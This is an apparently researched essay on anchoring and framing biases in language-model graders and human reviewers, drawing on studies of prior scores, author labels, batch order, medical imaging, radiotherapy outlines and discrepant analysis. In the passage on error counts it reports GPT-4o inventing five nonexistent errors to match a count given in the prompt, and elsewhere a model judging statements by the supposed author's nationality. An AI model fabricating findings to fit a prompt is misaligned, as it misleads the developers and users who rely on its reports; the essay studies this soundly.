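Seven of the eight models gave lower scores. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, but its change in score and the rise in its acceptance rate could both easily be due to chance. Acceptance rates don't closely follow average scores because they depend on how many scores are near 4. Gemma's average score hardly changed, for example, but it accepted noticeably fewer texts.

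Larger models were not clearly less prone to anchoring. The smallest of the three Llama models shifted most and the middle one least. The two best-known commercial models shifted more than any of the others. The effect was weakest for code review, averaging −0.05, compared with about −0.3 for the other three kinds of text.

A shift of this size could hide real progress. Suppose a developer is testing whether revision improves a system's answers, and GPT-4.1 grades the first drafts without metadata and the revisions with the old score attached. If revision improves the answers by 0.4 points, the drop of 0.41 would cancel the gain.

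### Is it the number that matters?

The experiment can't isolate the effect of the earlier score, because the third condition also added an attempt count and changed the layout of the metadata. Every earlier score was also below the pass mark, which implied that someone had already rejected the text. A grader might become stricter with any rejected text, whatever its score. Testing high scores as well would have helped distinguish general strictness from a pull toward the earlier score.

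Kapetanovic and colleagues examined the probabilities that GPT-4.1 gave to each possible digit of its score. For one piece of creative writing, its average score was 5.00 without metadata, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 when it included an earlier score. The probability that the score began with a 5 fell from 93% to almost zero, and the probability that it began with a 4 rose from 7% to almost 100%. They call this pattern threshold-like because the presence of the metadata mattered, but it made hardly any difference whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9.

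However, the evidence for a threshold is weak. The first digit of a score doesn't show a change from 4.5 to 4.2. The value of the earlier score also mattered for another text, a summary, where each additional point raised GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27. This is roughly the effect of giving the earlier score a weight of a quarter, which is close to the weight people usually give to advice. The researchers probed three Llama models in the same way. Only the smallest showed part of the pattern, and the other two barely reacted to the metadata.

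A better test would vary only how the number is described and keep the rest of the prompt the same. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, describes such a design for factual estimates. It presents the same high or low number once as the output of a random-number generator and once as a figure from a reliable source, so any difference in how much the number shifts the estimate must come from the description.

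Models do seem to anchor more on relevant numbers than on irrelevant ones. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, asked some questions after a comparison with a high or low value and others after an unrelated remark, such as that a slot machine had stopped on 114. GPT-4o showed a clear effect on 37% of the questions that followed a comparison and 13% of those that followed an unrelated remark, although the criteria for a clear effect differed between the two. An earlier grade is a relevant number, so results for random numbers probably understate its influence.

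### Wrong labels on company data

Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 items from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. People had labelled each item as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier, built on Llama-3-8B, had mislabelled about half of them, and GPT-4.1 then labelled them again.

Of the 222 items that the classifier had mislabelled, GPT-4.1 correctly labelled 48 without metadata, 51 when the prompt mentioned a revision, and 25 when the prompt included the classifier's wrong label. The correction rate fell from 21.6% without metadata to 11.3% with the wrong label, which the paper describes as anchoring blocking 48% of error corrections.

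In the same data, GPT-4.1 chose the classifier's wrong label for 146 items when the prompt omitted that label and for 181 when the prompt included it. It therefore adopted a net 35 of the 76 labels it would otherwise have disagreed with, an adoption rate of 0.46. This is about the same as the rate for the experts and analysts who assigned topics with a model's help.

For the 219 items that the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers replaced its label with a wrong one chosen at random. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. It switched to the assigned wrong label on 17 (10.18%) of the 167 items it had labelled correctly without metadata. The net adoption rate was only about 0.08. GPT-4.1 probably adopts the classifier's real errors more readily than random ones, since it often made the same errors by itself. Experiments that plant random labels may therefore underestimate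 anchoring in a working pipeline.

They can also exaggerate the damage to accuracy, because GPT-4.1 never received a correct label in either experiment. In normal use, the classifier's label would be correct for those 219 items, 52 of which GPT-4.1 got wrong alone. If GPT-4.1 adopted correct labels at the same rate of 0.46, it would fix 24 of those errors, about as many as the 23 corrections it lost elsewhere. Its overall accuracy would stay at 49%, but its agreement with the classifier would rise from 71% to 84%. A company that used GPT-4.1 to check the classifier would then think better of the classifier, even though the classifier had not improved.

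### Do reasoning and warnings help?

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two additions to the prompt. One told GPT-4.1 to analyse each criterion separately before scoring, and the other told it to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. For the summary, the average scores were:

| Added instruction | Without metadata | With an earlier score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
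| Reason step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Disregard metadata | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

Neither instruction reduced the difference. Step-by-step reasoning seems to increase it, but only because it raised the score when there was no metadata. With an earlier score in the prompt, the result was almost the same as with no instruction.

The warning did stop the size of the earlier score from mattering, since an old score of 1.0 now lowered the new score about as much as a 3.9 did. It also worked better on the company's labels. With the warning, accuracy on the items the classifier had labelled correctly was 74.4% whether or not the prompt included a wrong label, and only 4.3% of correct judgements changed to that label. Perhaps the warning removes the pull toward a particular value but the grader is still stricter with anything described as a failed attempt, though a single summary is too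 little evidence to settle this.

Step-by-step reasoning had mixed results on the company data. With it, GPT-4.1 changed 13.4% of correct judgements to the wrong label, though the difference from the plain prompt could be due to chance. On the classifier's errors, it raised the correction rate to 22.5% with the wrong label in the prompt, slightly above the plain prompt's rate without the label. But it lowered accuracy on the other items from 76% to 68% when there was no metadata, so it may have just led GPT-4.1 to disagree with the classifier more often.

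Other studies disagree about whether such prompts work. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite a survey of six biases by Sumita and colleagues, which found that making models aware of a bias was effective. Huang and colleagues found that asking a model to think carefully did not help. A two-step method, in which the model first set out a standard for its answer, reduced the share of anchored questions from 34.7% to 24.7% for Llama-3.1-8B but made no difference for Qwen2.5-7B. Jhang cites work by Lou and Sun in which stronger GPT models still anchored despite step-by-step reasoning and instructions to ignore the anchor.

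Models trained to reason may anchor less than models that are only prompted to reason. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the two reasoning models anchored on 22% and 25% of questions, compared with 27% for GPT-4o and about 60% for the smallest model. Still, one of the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, lowered its scores by 0.27 in the grading experiment. Deleting the old score is more dependable than any of these remedies because a language model, unlike a person who has already seen the score, can start each grading task with a prompt that never contained it.

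### Tests on newer models

The newest commercial graders in Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment date from 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated it with the leading models of late 2026. Tests on related tasks suggest that anchoring has not disappeared. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models released in 2025 or later with increasing amounts of reasoning. The models still anchored in the same direction as people, whereas four of the five other biases ran in the opposite direction.

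Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to find the errors in 123 short passages. In some prompts, Yang overstated the number of errors in the passage by two, and in others understated it by two. This four-error difference changed the number of errors GPT-5.4 reported by 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's count by 3.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count changed by only 0.1, but the model reported too few errors whichever prompt it got, so it wasn't necessarily more careful.

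Yang notes that the models may have been following instructions rather than anchoring, but the practical risk is much the same. When the prompt said that one passage had six errors, GPT-4o repeated the one real error it had found without being given a count and invented five more. A grader whose prompt contains another grader's error count might also invent errors to match it. Supplying the correct count made the models look much better at counting errors but barely improved their corrections.

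How a model receives information can matter as much as the model's age. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models, including Opus 5 and versions of GPT-5.6. When the models searched for evidence themselves, the order of the first results changed the answers of nine of them, by 8 to 66 percentage points. When the prompt supplied all the documents in full, the test detected an effect in only one model. This is mildly encouraging for graders that receive everything at once, though the anchors were pieces of evidence rather than verdicts.

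Confidence may explain some of the variation. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models resisted anchors when they were confident and remained susceptible when they were unsure, whether or not they were right. Anchors would then influence a grader most on borderline answers, where a small shift changes the verdict.

### Who supposedly wrote the answer

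Telling a grader who wrote an answer can also influence its judgment. This is a framing effect, since the label contains no verdict on the answer. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose the better of two answers, then swapped the author labels. The models tended to prefer answers attributed to an expert over those attributed to an ordinary person, a person over a language model, and a language model over an unknown author.

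*The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier version of the study, found that swapping the labels "expert" and "unknown" on factual questions changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 18 percentage points. Swapping "human" and "unknown" changed this by 7 points on factual questions and 14 points on creative writing. The models' written reasons almost never mentioned the labels, so a developer can't rule out such influence by reading a grader's explanations.

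In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people and 13 AI models judged literary passages with true and false author labels. Labeling a passage as human-written raised the share of people who chose it by 13.7 percentage points and the share of models by 34.3.

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, found that labeling an author as human or machine had a much smaller effect. Four models rated how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on social and political topics. Attributing a statement to "a person" or to a language model changed the average rating by less than one point out of 100. The tasks may explain the contrast, since most of these ratings were above 90 whatever the label, whereas a choice between two similar passages can change with a slight preference.

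Nationality mattered more: when the prompt attributed the statements to a person from China, DeepSeek's reasoning model lowered its ratings by 6 points on average and by 24 on international politics. The fall in agreement from 95% to 15% that Kapetanovic and colleagues cite from the study comes from a single statement about the war in Ukraine. The model's explanation was that the statement departed from China's official position. It had apparently judged whether the statement suited its supposed author rather than whether the statement was sound.

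### Earlier items in a batch

Developers sometimes save money by putting several items into one prompt, but a grader's judgment of one item can then affect its judgment of the next. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, had four models rate passages from 0 to 3 for relevance to a search. Each batch began with passages that human assessors had rated either 0 or 3 and ended with passages they had rated 2. The models usually scored the final passages lower when the batch began with 3s than when it began with 0s. The exception was Llama 2 70B, which showed no clear effect in one of the longer batches and a slight opposite effect in the longest.

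This is a contrast effect, which works in the opposite direction to anchoring on an old score. An earlier score for the same text tends to pull the new score toward it, but good examples of other texts raise the standard of comparison. Human assessors show the same effect, according to research by Scholer and colleagues that the paper cites. In *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process* (Toker, Sarne and Schler, 2024), crowd workers scored how positive customer reviews were. Those who started with very positive reviews gave lower scores overall, and those who started with very negative ones gave higher scores. Errors were 19% larger on the first five reviews than on the last five.

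Grading answers in batches can therefore distort a comparison of systems if one system's answers always follow those of an excellent system. Shuffling the answers helps, as varying the combinations did for translations shown side by side. Grading each answer in a separate prompt avoids the problem.

Earlier items can also help. Toker and colleagues reduced the average error by 19% by starting with three carefully chosen reviews, but by only about 7% with three random ones. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) applies a similar idea to automated graders, adding a scored example to the prompt to keep the grader's scoring consistent. Every candidate answer to a question gets the same example, so the example should affect them more evenly than the accidental order of a batch does.

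Another approach is to ask the model to adopt a personality. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, found that some personalities reduced the contrast effect, but the most effective one differed between models. They did not check whether the labels became more accurate.

### Chains of verdicts

*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) found that language models differ in how their ratings change when they see other people's opinions. Six models rated the same answers with and without the opinions of six named people in the prompt. The researchers wrote these opinions to be all correct, all wrong or evenly divided. On questions about common misconceptions, Mistral gave higher ratings when the people were all correct and lower ones when they were all wrong. Four other models, including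 GPT-5.4-mini, did the reverse, and Qwen hardly changed. Correct opinions may have exposed faults in the answer that these four models would otherwise have missed. The measure doesn't show whether a model agreed with the people, and the people gave opinions on the question, not grades for the answer.

More direct evidence of copying comes from tasks other than grading. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) gave 13 models information about what other models were currently recommending. All 13 moved away from the choices they made independently, and models without built-in reasoning moved two to three times as far as reasoning models.

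Graders can make the same mistakes even when they don't see one another's verdicts. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine graders overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to about two independent graders. Showing each grader the previous verdicts might reduce that number further.

Human reviewers may also be anchored, in which case their review may not break such a chain. Suppose a first grader marks 200 of 1,000 answers wrongly, and reviewers who can see its marks correct half of the errors. The database stores the remaining 100 errors as human labels, and a second grader receives these labels in its prompt. Without seeing them, it would have disagreed with 60. If it adopts labels at GPT-4.1's rate of 0.46, it will disagree with only about 32. Two models and a person then appear to support the other 68 errors, even though the person was partly influenced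 by the first model's marks and the second model by the resulting labels.

Nobody appears to have measured this combined effect. The preference for human authors suggests that graders might also give extra weight to a verdict labelled as human, but a preference about writing may not extend to marks. A test would have to give a grader the same wrong mark and vary whether it is attributed to another model, a person who worked alone, or a person who had reviewed a model's mark. Existing records may not help much, because a database that keeps only the final human label doesn't show whether the reviewer had seen a machine's suggestion first.

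## Which findings from medicine, forensics, survey coding and exam marking carry over?

Doctors, fingerprint examiners, survey coders and exam markers also check judgements that a machine or a colleague made first. Some have an advantage over people who grade AI output, because a biopsy or a better laboratory test can later show who was right. Findings from these fields carry over to grading only where the same conditions hold.

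### Wrong suggestions on medical images

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for findings in breast images. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its suggestions were correct for the first 10, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

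| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. The most experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice but had only five members.

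The 60-point fall among inexperienced readers is the difference between their accuracy with correct suggestions and with wrong ones. Every reader saw a suggestion on every mammogram, so the study has no measure of their accuracy without one. If they would have been right 65% of the time alone, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 15 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 45.

A smaller experiment did include unaided reading. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Long experience may therefore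 protect readers better than the mammogram results suggest, though each group was again tiny.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) objects that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. This objection is weaker for automated grading, where error rates can be that high. The older classifier in Kapetanovic and colleagues' test, for example, had mislabelled about half of the company's items.

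The mammogram figures show that a developer could overestimate a system's accuracy by scoring it against ratings from readers who saw its suggestions. The system was right on 28 of the 40 test mammograms, or 70%. If the percentages in the table apply to those 40, it would match up to 80% of the inexperienced readers' ratings and up to 74% of the very experienced readers' ratings. These are upper limits because some readers who rejected a wrong suggestion may have chosen another wrong category. The inexperienced readers' ratings would be about 62% accurate, compared with 70% if they had copied every suggestion.

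Radiologists also make errors of omission. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the fall may not apply to everyday screening.

### Outlines that doctors correct

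Before radiotherapy, software often outlines the area to treat on a scan, and a doctor corrects the outline. In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the software's error remains after this review.

Thirteen physicians corrected outlines on scans of patients with bladder cancer. Over three sessions, every physician received outlines for each scan from two programs and from a simple copying method, without knowing the source of each. The main analysis covered 13 stretches of boundary where the two programs differed by more than 5 mm. Nearby landmarks such as bone showed where each stretch should be.

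In 151 of 169 comparisons, the outline that was worse before correction was still worse afterwards. The physicians noticed the larger errors, and in 119 comparisons they moved the worse outline further than the better one. But on average about 70% of the original error remained. The most effective physician left 43% of it, and the least effective left essentially all of it. Physicians with more than two years' outlining experience did somewhat better than those with less.

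This design is stronger than most in earlier research on anchoring. The same physician corrected the same stretch of boundary from different starting points, so the difficulty of the scan can't explain why the results differed. A consensus outline built from all 13 physicians' corrections still kept 62% of the error, which was not significantly better than the figure for individual physicians.

Hospitals' corrected outlines are a convenient reference for testing outlining software, but they would understate its errors, as assisted scores understate GEMBA's. A program that is 10 mm off at some point would appear to be only 3 mm off. Guberina and colleagues did not score any software this way, but they warn that a consensus among people who started from faulty outlines may be wrong.

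In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025), two experienced oncologists outlined the prostate and nearby organs by hand, and two months later corrected a program's outlines of the same patients. A panel of three specialists drew the reference outlines. The Dice coefficient measures how much two outlines overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines.

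| Comparison | Prostate | Bladder |
|---|---|---|
| The two oncologists with each other, by hand | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| The two oncologists with each other, correcting | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| First oncologist with the reference, by hand | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| First oncologist with the reference, correcting | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Second oncologist with the reference, by hand | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Second oncologist with the reference, correcting | 0.80 | 0.94 |
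| Uncorrected program with the reference | 0.74 | 0.93 |

For the prostate, correcting made the oncologists agree more with each other and less with the reference. Correcting did no harm for the bladder, which has a clear edge, and may have helped. The size of these effects is uncertain because the study had only two oncologists, who always worked by hand first.

A third study found no such drawback. In *Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool*, oncologists accepted corrected automatic outlines in 89 of 96 judgements and hand-drawn ones in 85, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But acceptability is a lenient test, and an acceptable outline can still be closer to the program's version than one drawn by hand would be.

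Arjmandi and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't involve bias. The oncologists may have stopped correcting an outline once it was good enough to treat the patient. New treatment plans based on the corrected outlines met the hospital's criteria. An outline can therefore be safe for treatment but unfit for testing the program that drafted it. The same applies when a reviewer corrects an AI-written report only until it is fit to send to a client. If the developer later collects those reports as reference answers, they will include the AI's choices that were merely tolerable.

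The partial correction that Guberina and colleagues measured should carry over to numerical scores, marked errors and edited reference answers, which a reviewer can partly correct. It doesn't apply directly to pass or fail marks, which a reviewer must either keep or reverse.

### Discrepant analysis

In the 1990s, laboratories had trouble measuring the accuracy of new tests that detect the DNA of bacteria such as chlamydia. They compared the new tests with the established method, culture, which involves trying to grow the bacteria from a sample and misses some infections. When a new test detected an infection that culture had missed, the result counted as a false alarm.

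Many laboratories responded with discrepant analysis. They ran a third test on the samples where the new test and the old one disagreed, changed the old result wherever the third test contradicted it, and recalculated the new test's accuracy. Where the two tests agreed, they assumed both were right.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises against this practice. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* explains the problem with an example of 220 people, 51 of whom have the condition. The third test in the example is always right.

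| | Old test: positive | Old test: negative | After retesting: positive | After retesting: negative | Truth: positive | Truth: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New test positive | 40 | 5 | 45 | 0 | 44 | 1 |
| New test negative | 4 | 171 | 1 | 174 | 7 | 168 |

The tests disagree on nine people. Retesting shows that the new test was right about eight of them, so the laboratory changes the old results for those eight. The new test's sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom it detects, now appears to be 45/46 (98%), but it is really 44/51 (86%).

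The difference comes from people nobody retested. Six of the 171 who tested negative on both tests have the condition, and one of the 40 who tested positive on both does not. These seven errors count as correct results for the new test because the old test made them too.

Retesting only the disagreements can never lower the new test's apparent accuracy, because it can turn a disagreement into an agreement but not the reverse. The FDA points out that even a coin toss would raise it. In the example, tossing a coin for each of the nine disagreements would raise agreement from 95.9% to about 98% on average.

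Retesting can still bring the estimate closer to the truth. Let s be the number of errors that both tests make and o the number that only the old test makes. With two possible results and a perfect third test,

true number correct = number of agreements before retesting + o − s

true number correct = number of agreements after retesting − s.

The count is off by the difference between o and s before retesting and too high by s afterwards, so retesting improves the estimate of overall accuracy only when o is more than twice s. In the FDA's example, o is 8 and s is 7, so the original figure of 95.9% is much closer to the true 96.4% than the revised 99.5%.

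Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, also note that a new test's sensitivity can be estimated by comparing it with the old test or by retesting only the cases where the two disagree, and that neither estimate is always less biased. In their made-up example, retesting comes closer. The true sensitivity is 95.6%, comparison with the old test gives 90%, and retesting the disagreements gives 98.6%.

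*Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates* partly defended the method at the time. It concluded that, for DNA-based tests, the bias in specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative) was small and generally less than the bias from relying on culture, but it was more cautious about sensitivity. Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, rejected the defence even for specificity and called the method unscientific, because a new test should have no part in determining who is really ill.

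Sensitivity is more easily distorted than specificity. In FDA's example, the revised table counts the six missed patients as people without the condition. They are a small fraction of that group but more than a tenth of the people who have the condition. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* likewise found that the overestimate of sensitivity depends especially on the share of abnormal samples when that share is low.

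Rechecking only the disagreements between a grader and human labels can make the grader seem better at finding rare failures than it is. For example, a grader might catch 12 of the 20 dangerous answers in a set of 1,000 chatbot answers and raise no false alarms, while the original human labels miss 5 of the 8 it overlooked. If experts recheck only the disagreements, they will know of 15 dangerous answers, and the grader's sensitivity will appear to be 80% instead of 60%. Its apparent accuracy will rise only from 99.2% to 99.7%, so a developer who looks only at accuracy may not notice the problem.

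Real evaluations show that the method can make a test look more accurate than it is. In *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay*, a test for one cause of pneumonia had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 96% before retesting, and 100% for both afterwards. The revised table contains 14 positive samples, but the original has only 10 agreed positives and 3 disagreements, so something besides the disagreements must have changed.

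Studies still differ in how they use retest results. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports that agreement on positive samples "improved to 95.3%" after retesting. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* takes a more careful approach. A third test agreed with the new system in 55 of 86 disagreements, but the researchers changed no results because the third test could also be wrong and they had run it only on samples where the first two tests disagreed.

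The sound remedy is to retest some of the samples on which the first two tests agree, too. In Hawkins and colleagues' example, the laboratory has 3,000 samples. It applies a third test to 200 chosen at random from each of the four combinations of results, then weights each group by its actual size. This gives the correct sensitivity of 95.6%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points. The 800 retests are as informative as retesting about 1,450 samples chosen without regard to the first two results.

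### Relabelling only where a model disagrees

Developers of AI benchmarks face the same problem as the laboratories when a model seems better than the labels used to score it. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) studied four datasets used to test whether a text is consistent with its source. They combined the answers of four language models, including GPT-4, on 640 items. Two experts then relabelled the items where the combined answer differed from the original label.

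The experts did not see the original label or the models' answer, so they couldn't anchor on either. But the models' output determined which labels the experts checked, and every other label stayed as it was, so the corrected labels were still not independent of the models.

The published percentages imply about 182 disagreements. The experts sided with the models on 84 and with the original labels on 98, which raises the combined models' accuracy from 72% (458 of 640) to 85% (542 of 640). By the rule for discrepant analysis, 85% is closer to the truth than 72% as long as fewer than 42 of the 458 unchecked labels are wrong. That seems plausible, so Nahum and colleagues are probably right that the original labels made language models look worse than they were. But if the experts were right, 85% is an upper limit, and the true figure is about 81% if 5% of the unchecked labels are wrong.

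The experts' judgements were also uncertain. They initially agreed on only 76% of the items they relabelled, and on 93% after discussion. The selection favoured difficult items, but laboratories would still be unlikely to call such a check a reference standard.

Correcting the labels changed the ranking of the nine models that Nahum and colleagues tested. GPT-4 rose from third to first, and PaLM 2, which had also been used to select the items, rose from sixth to third. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model, fell from second to eighth. It was trained on the datasets' original labels, so it may have reproduced their errors and been marked right for them before the correction. GPT-4o wasn't used to select the items, yet its accuracy rose by 9 percentage points, almost as much as GPT-4's 10. Bias toward the models used for selection therefore can't explain most of the improvement, although GPT-4o is closely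 related to GPT-4.

It could still decide which of two closely matched models scores higher. Suppose two equally good models, M and X, are tested on 1,000 items, 100 of which have the wrong label. Each model is right on 810 of the correctly labelled items and 60 of the mislabelled ones, and their errors are unrelated. Experts recheck every item on which M disagrees with the label.

| | M | X |
|---|---|---|
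| True accuracy | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| Against the original labels | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| After rechecking M's disagreements | 91.0% | 86.2% |
| After rechecking both models' disagreements | 88.6% | 88.6% |

M gains nearly 5 points on X because the experts correct every label that wrongly counted against M but leave every wrong label that M agrees with. X gave the right answer for 24 of those uncorrected items and is marked wrong on all of them. Rechecking every label that either model disagrees with restores the tie, but both scores are still too high, and a third model added later would be at a disadvantage.

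Checking disagreements also can't correct anchored labels. In the earlier example with grader G, reviewers adopted 100 of its 200 errors. If a perfect expert examines the 100 disagreements, the expert will find G wrong every time. G's measured accuracy will stay at 90% instead of its true 80%, because the adopted errors look like agreement and nobody examines them.

### Fingerprints, survey codes and exam marks

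When police search a fingerprint database, the software returns a ranked list of candidates, and an examiner compares each with the print from the crime scene. The order suggests which candidates are more likely to match. In an experiment published in 2012, Dror and colleagues varied the position of the true match in such lists. Its position affected how often examiners missed it, and they made more false identifications near the top of the list.

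That result should carry over to reviewers who go through a machine's ranked list, such as possible errors in a translation or passages that might support a claim. It is less relevant when the reviewer sees only one suggested mark for one answer. The comparison is also limited because a fingerprint has one true source, whereas several passages may support a claim equally well.

Some forensic laboratories require examiners to record the features of a crime-scene print before they see a candidate match, so that the candidate can't influence which features they notice. The rule works because examiners can describe the print without comparing it to another. Similarly, a reviewer can usually judge an AI system's answer on its own, before seeing the grader's mark.

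Survey offices turn people's descriptions of their jobs into standard codes, and a second coder often verifies the first one's work. A verifier who sees the first code only has to decide whether it is reasonable, while one who codes independently has to find a code. This difference matters most when several codes fit. "I look after children at a school" could describe a teaching assistant or a childcare worker, so a verifier might accept either code when shown it but would choose only one when coding independently. The same problem arises when labelling text by theme.

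When two coders work independently and a third settles only the cases where they disagree, a procedure called discrepant analysis, errors that both coders made stay in the data. This does little harm if coders rarely make the same mistake, but it does more harm if one coder is a language model and the other learned the job by correcting a language model's codes.

When an exam is marked twice, the second marker may or may not be shown the first mark. The experiment with Greek teachers comes close to this situation. Teachers who were given a wrong grade and believed it was a colleague's still left about half or more of the error in place.

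Having two markers also helps less if the second sees the first's mark. If both are equally reliable and work independently, averaging their marks cuts the typical error by 29%. If the second marker moves halfway toward the first mark, averaging cuts it by only 21%. The gap between the two marks also halves, so the marking looks more consistent even though the final mark is less accurate. The same calculation applies to averaging a person's score with an automated grader's, if the two are about equally reliable and their errors are unrelated.

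### What decides whether a finding transfers

Independent evidence of the correct answer matters most for claims about harm. In the MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden, which Sánchez reviews, radiologists read the mammograms of about 106,000 women with or without AI support. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, a measure of what the readers missed, were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000, against 1.76). The readers may well have followed some wrong AI suggestions, but screening with AI support still found more cancers overall.

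Graders of AI output can occasionally check labels against an outside truth. Running a program can show whether the code is correct, and researchers can plant errors whose location they know. In those cases, a developer can measure both whether suggestions change reviewers' labels and whether those changes improve the labels. Without an outside truth, the developer can measure only whether the labels change.

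The oncologists' results for the bladder and the prostate suggest that reviewers correct a machine's errors more completely when a task has one clear answer. Crowd workers showed a similar pattern when they caught most digit errors in emissions tables but few conceptual ones. Findings from tasks without one clear answer therefore apply best to grading open-ended answers, and may overstate anchoring on arithmetic or on quotations that a reviewer can look up.

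The rarity of errors is harder to allow for. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment saw a wrong suggestion in nearly a third of the test cases, while reviewers of a very accurate grader might see a wrong grade in one case out of fifty. Rarer errors could make reviewers less watchful, but they could also make each error more striking. None of these medical experiments varied the error rate, so none shows which effect is stronger.

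Expertise helped in every imaging study that compared more and less expert readers, and the most experienced readers of aneurysm scans apparently ignored the false findings. Crowd workers who grade specialist answers are more like the inexperienced readers, as are experts working outside their own subject, such as a cardiologist who checks a model's answers on skin diseases. Training in AI does not replace expertise in the subject. In a trial that Sánchez describes, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those who received wrong advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice.

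The laboratories' warning is more serious for AI because two language models may have learned from much the same text, and so may make many of the same errors. Culture and DNA-based tests work in quite different ways, so they have some chance of failing on different samples. The nine graders that were worth about two independent ones, and the two parsers that shared most of their answers, show how far errors can overlap. When a model related to the one being scored wrote the labels or chose which to recheck, s in the formulas above is likely to be large, and so is the overstatement.

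### Where the comparison breaks down

Subjective tasks have no equivalent of the third test. The FDA warns that a retest provides little or no usable information about a new test's performance unless the retest is itself a reference standard. An expert who decides whether a story is moving or a reply is too blunt only adds another opinion. Researchers can still show that seeing a machine's label changes people's labels, but results from radiology don't justify calling the changed labels errors.

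The medical findings are also a poor guide when the model is right more often than the reviewer. In a trial of diagnostic reasoning that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Access to the model helped the physicians little, perhaps because they stuck to their first ideas or asked the wrong questions, though the trial did not test these explanations. It does show that people aren't always drawn to a machine's answer, at least when they have to ask for it and can form their own view first.

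In such a case, telling reviewers to resist the model's answers would make the labels worse. When experts recheck the items where a strong model disagrees with the label, they will often find that the label was wrong, and correcting it improves the dataset. But the error rate measured against the corrected labels can still be badly wrong. Suppose the labels are wrong on 10% of items and the model on 2%, and half of the model's errors are also in the labels. The model agrees with the original labels on 90% of items and with the corrected ones on 99%, which is much closer to its true accuracy of 98%. But its measured error rate is now 1%, half the real rate, and a developer could discover this only by rechecking some items where the model and the label agree.

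## How should human review be arranged so that it still measures something?

The simplest way to keep a label independent of a grader is to collect it before the reviewer sees the grader's mark. The form can then show the mark and let the reviewer change the label, as long as it stores both the original and the revised label.

### Judging first

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether seeing an AI's rating before or after making a judgement affects that judgement. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three crimes and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI system also gave a rating, which contradicted the statements in the third case. Half gave their own rating before seeing the AI's, and the other half gave it afterwards.

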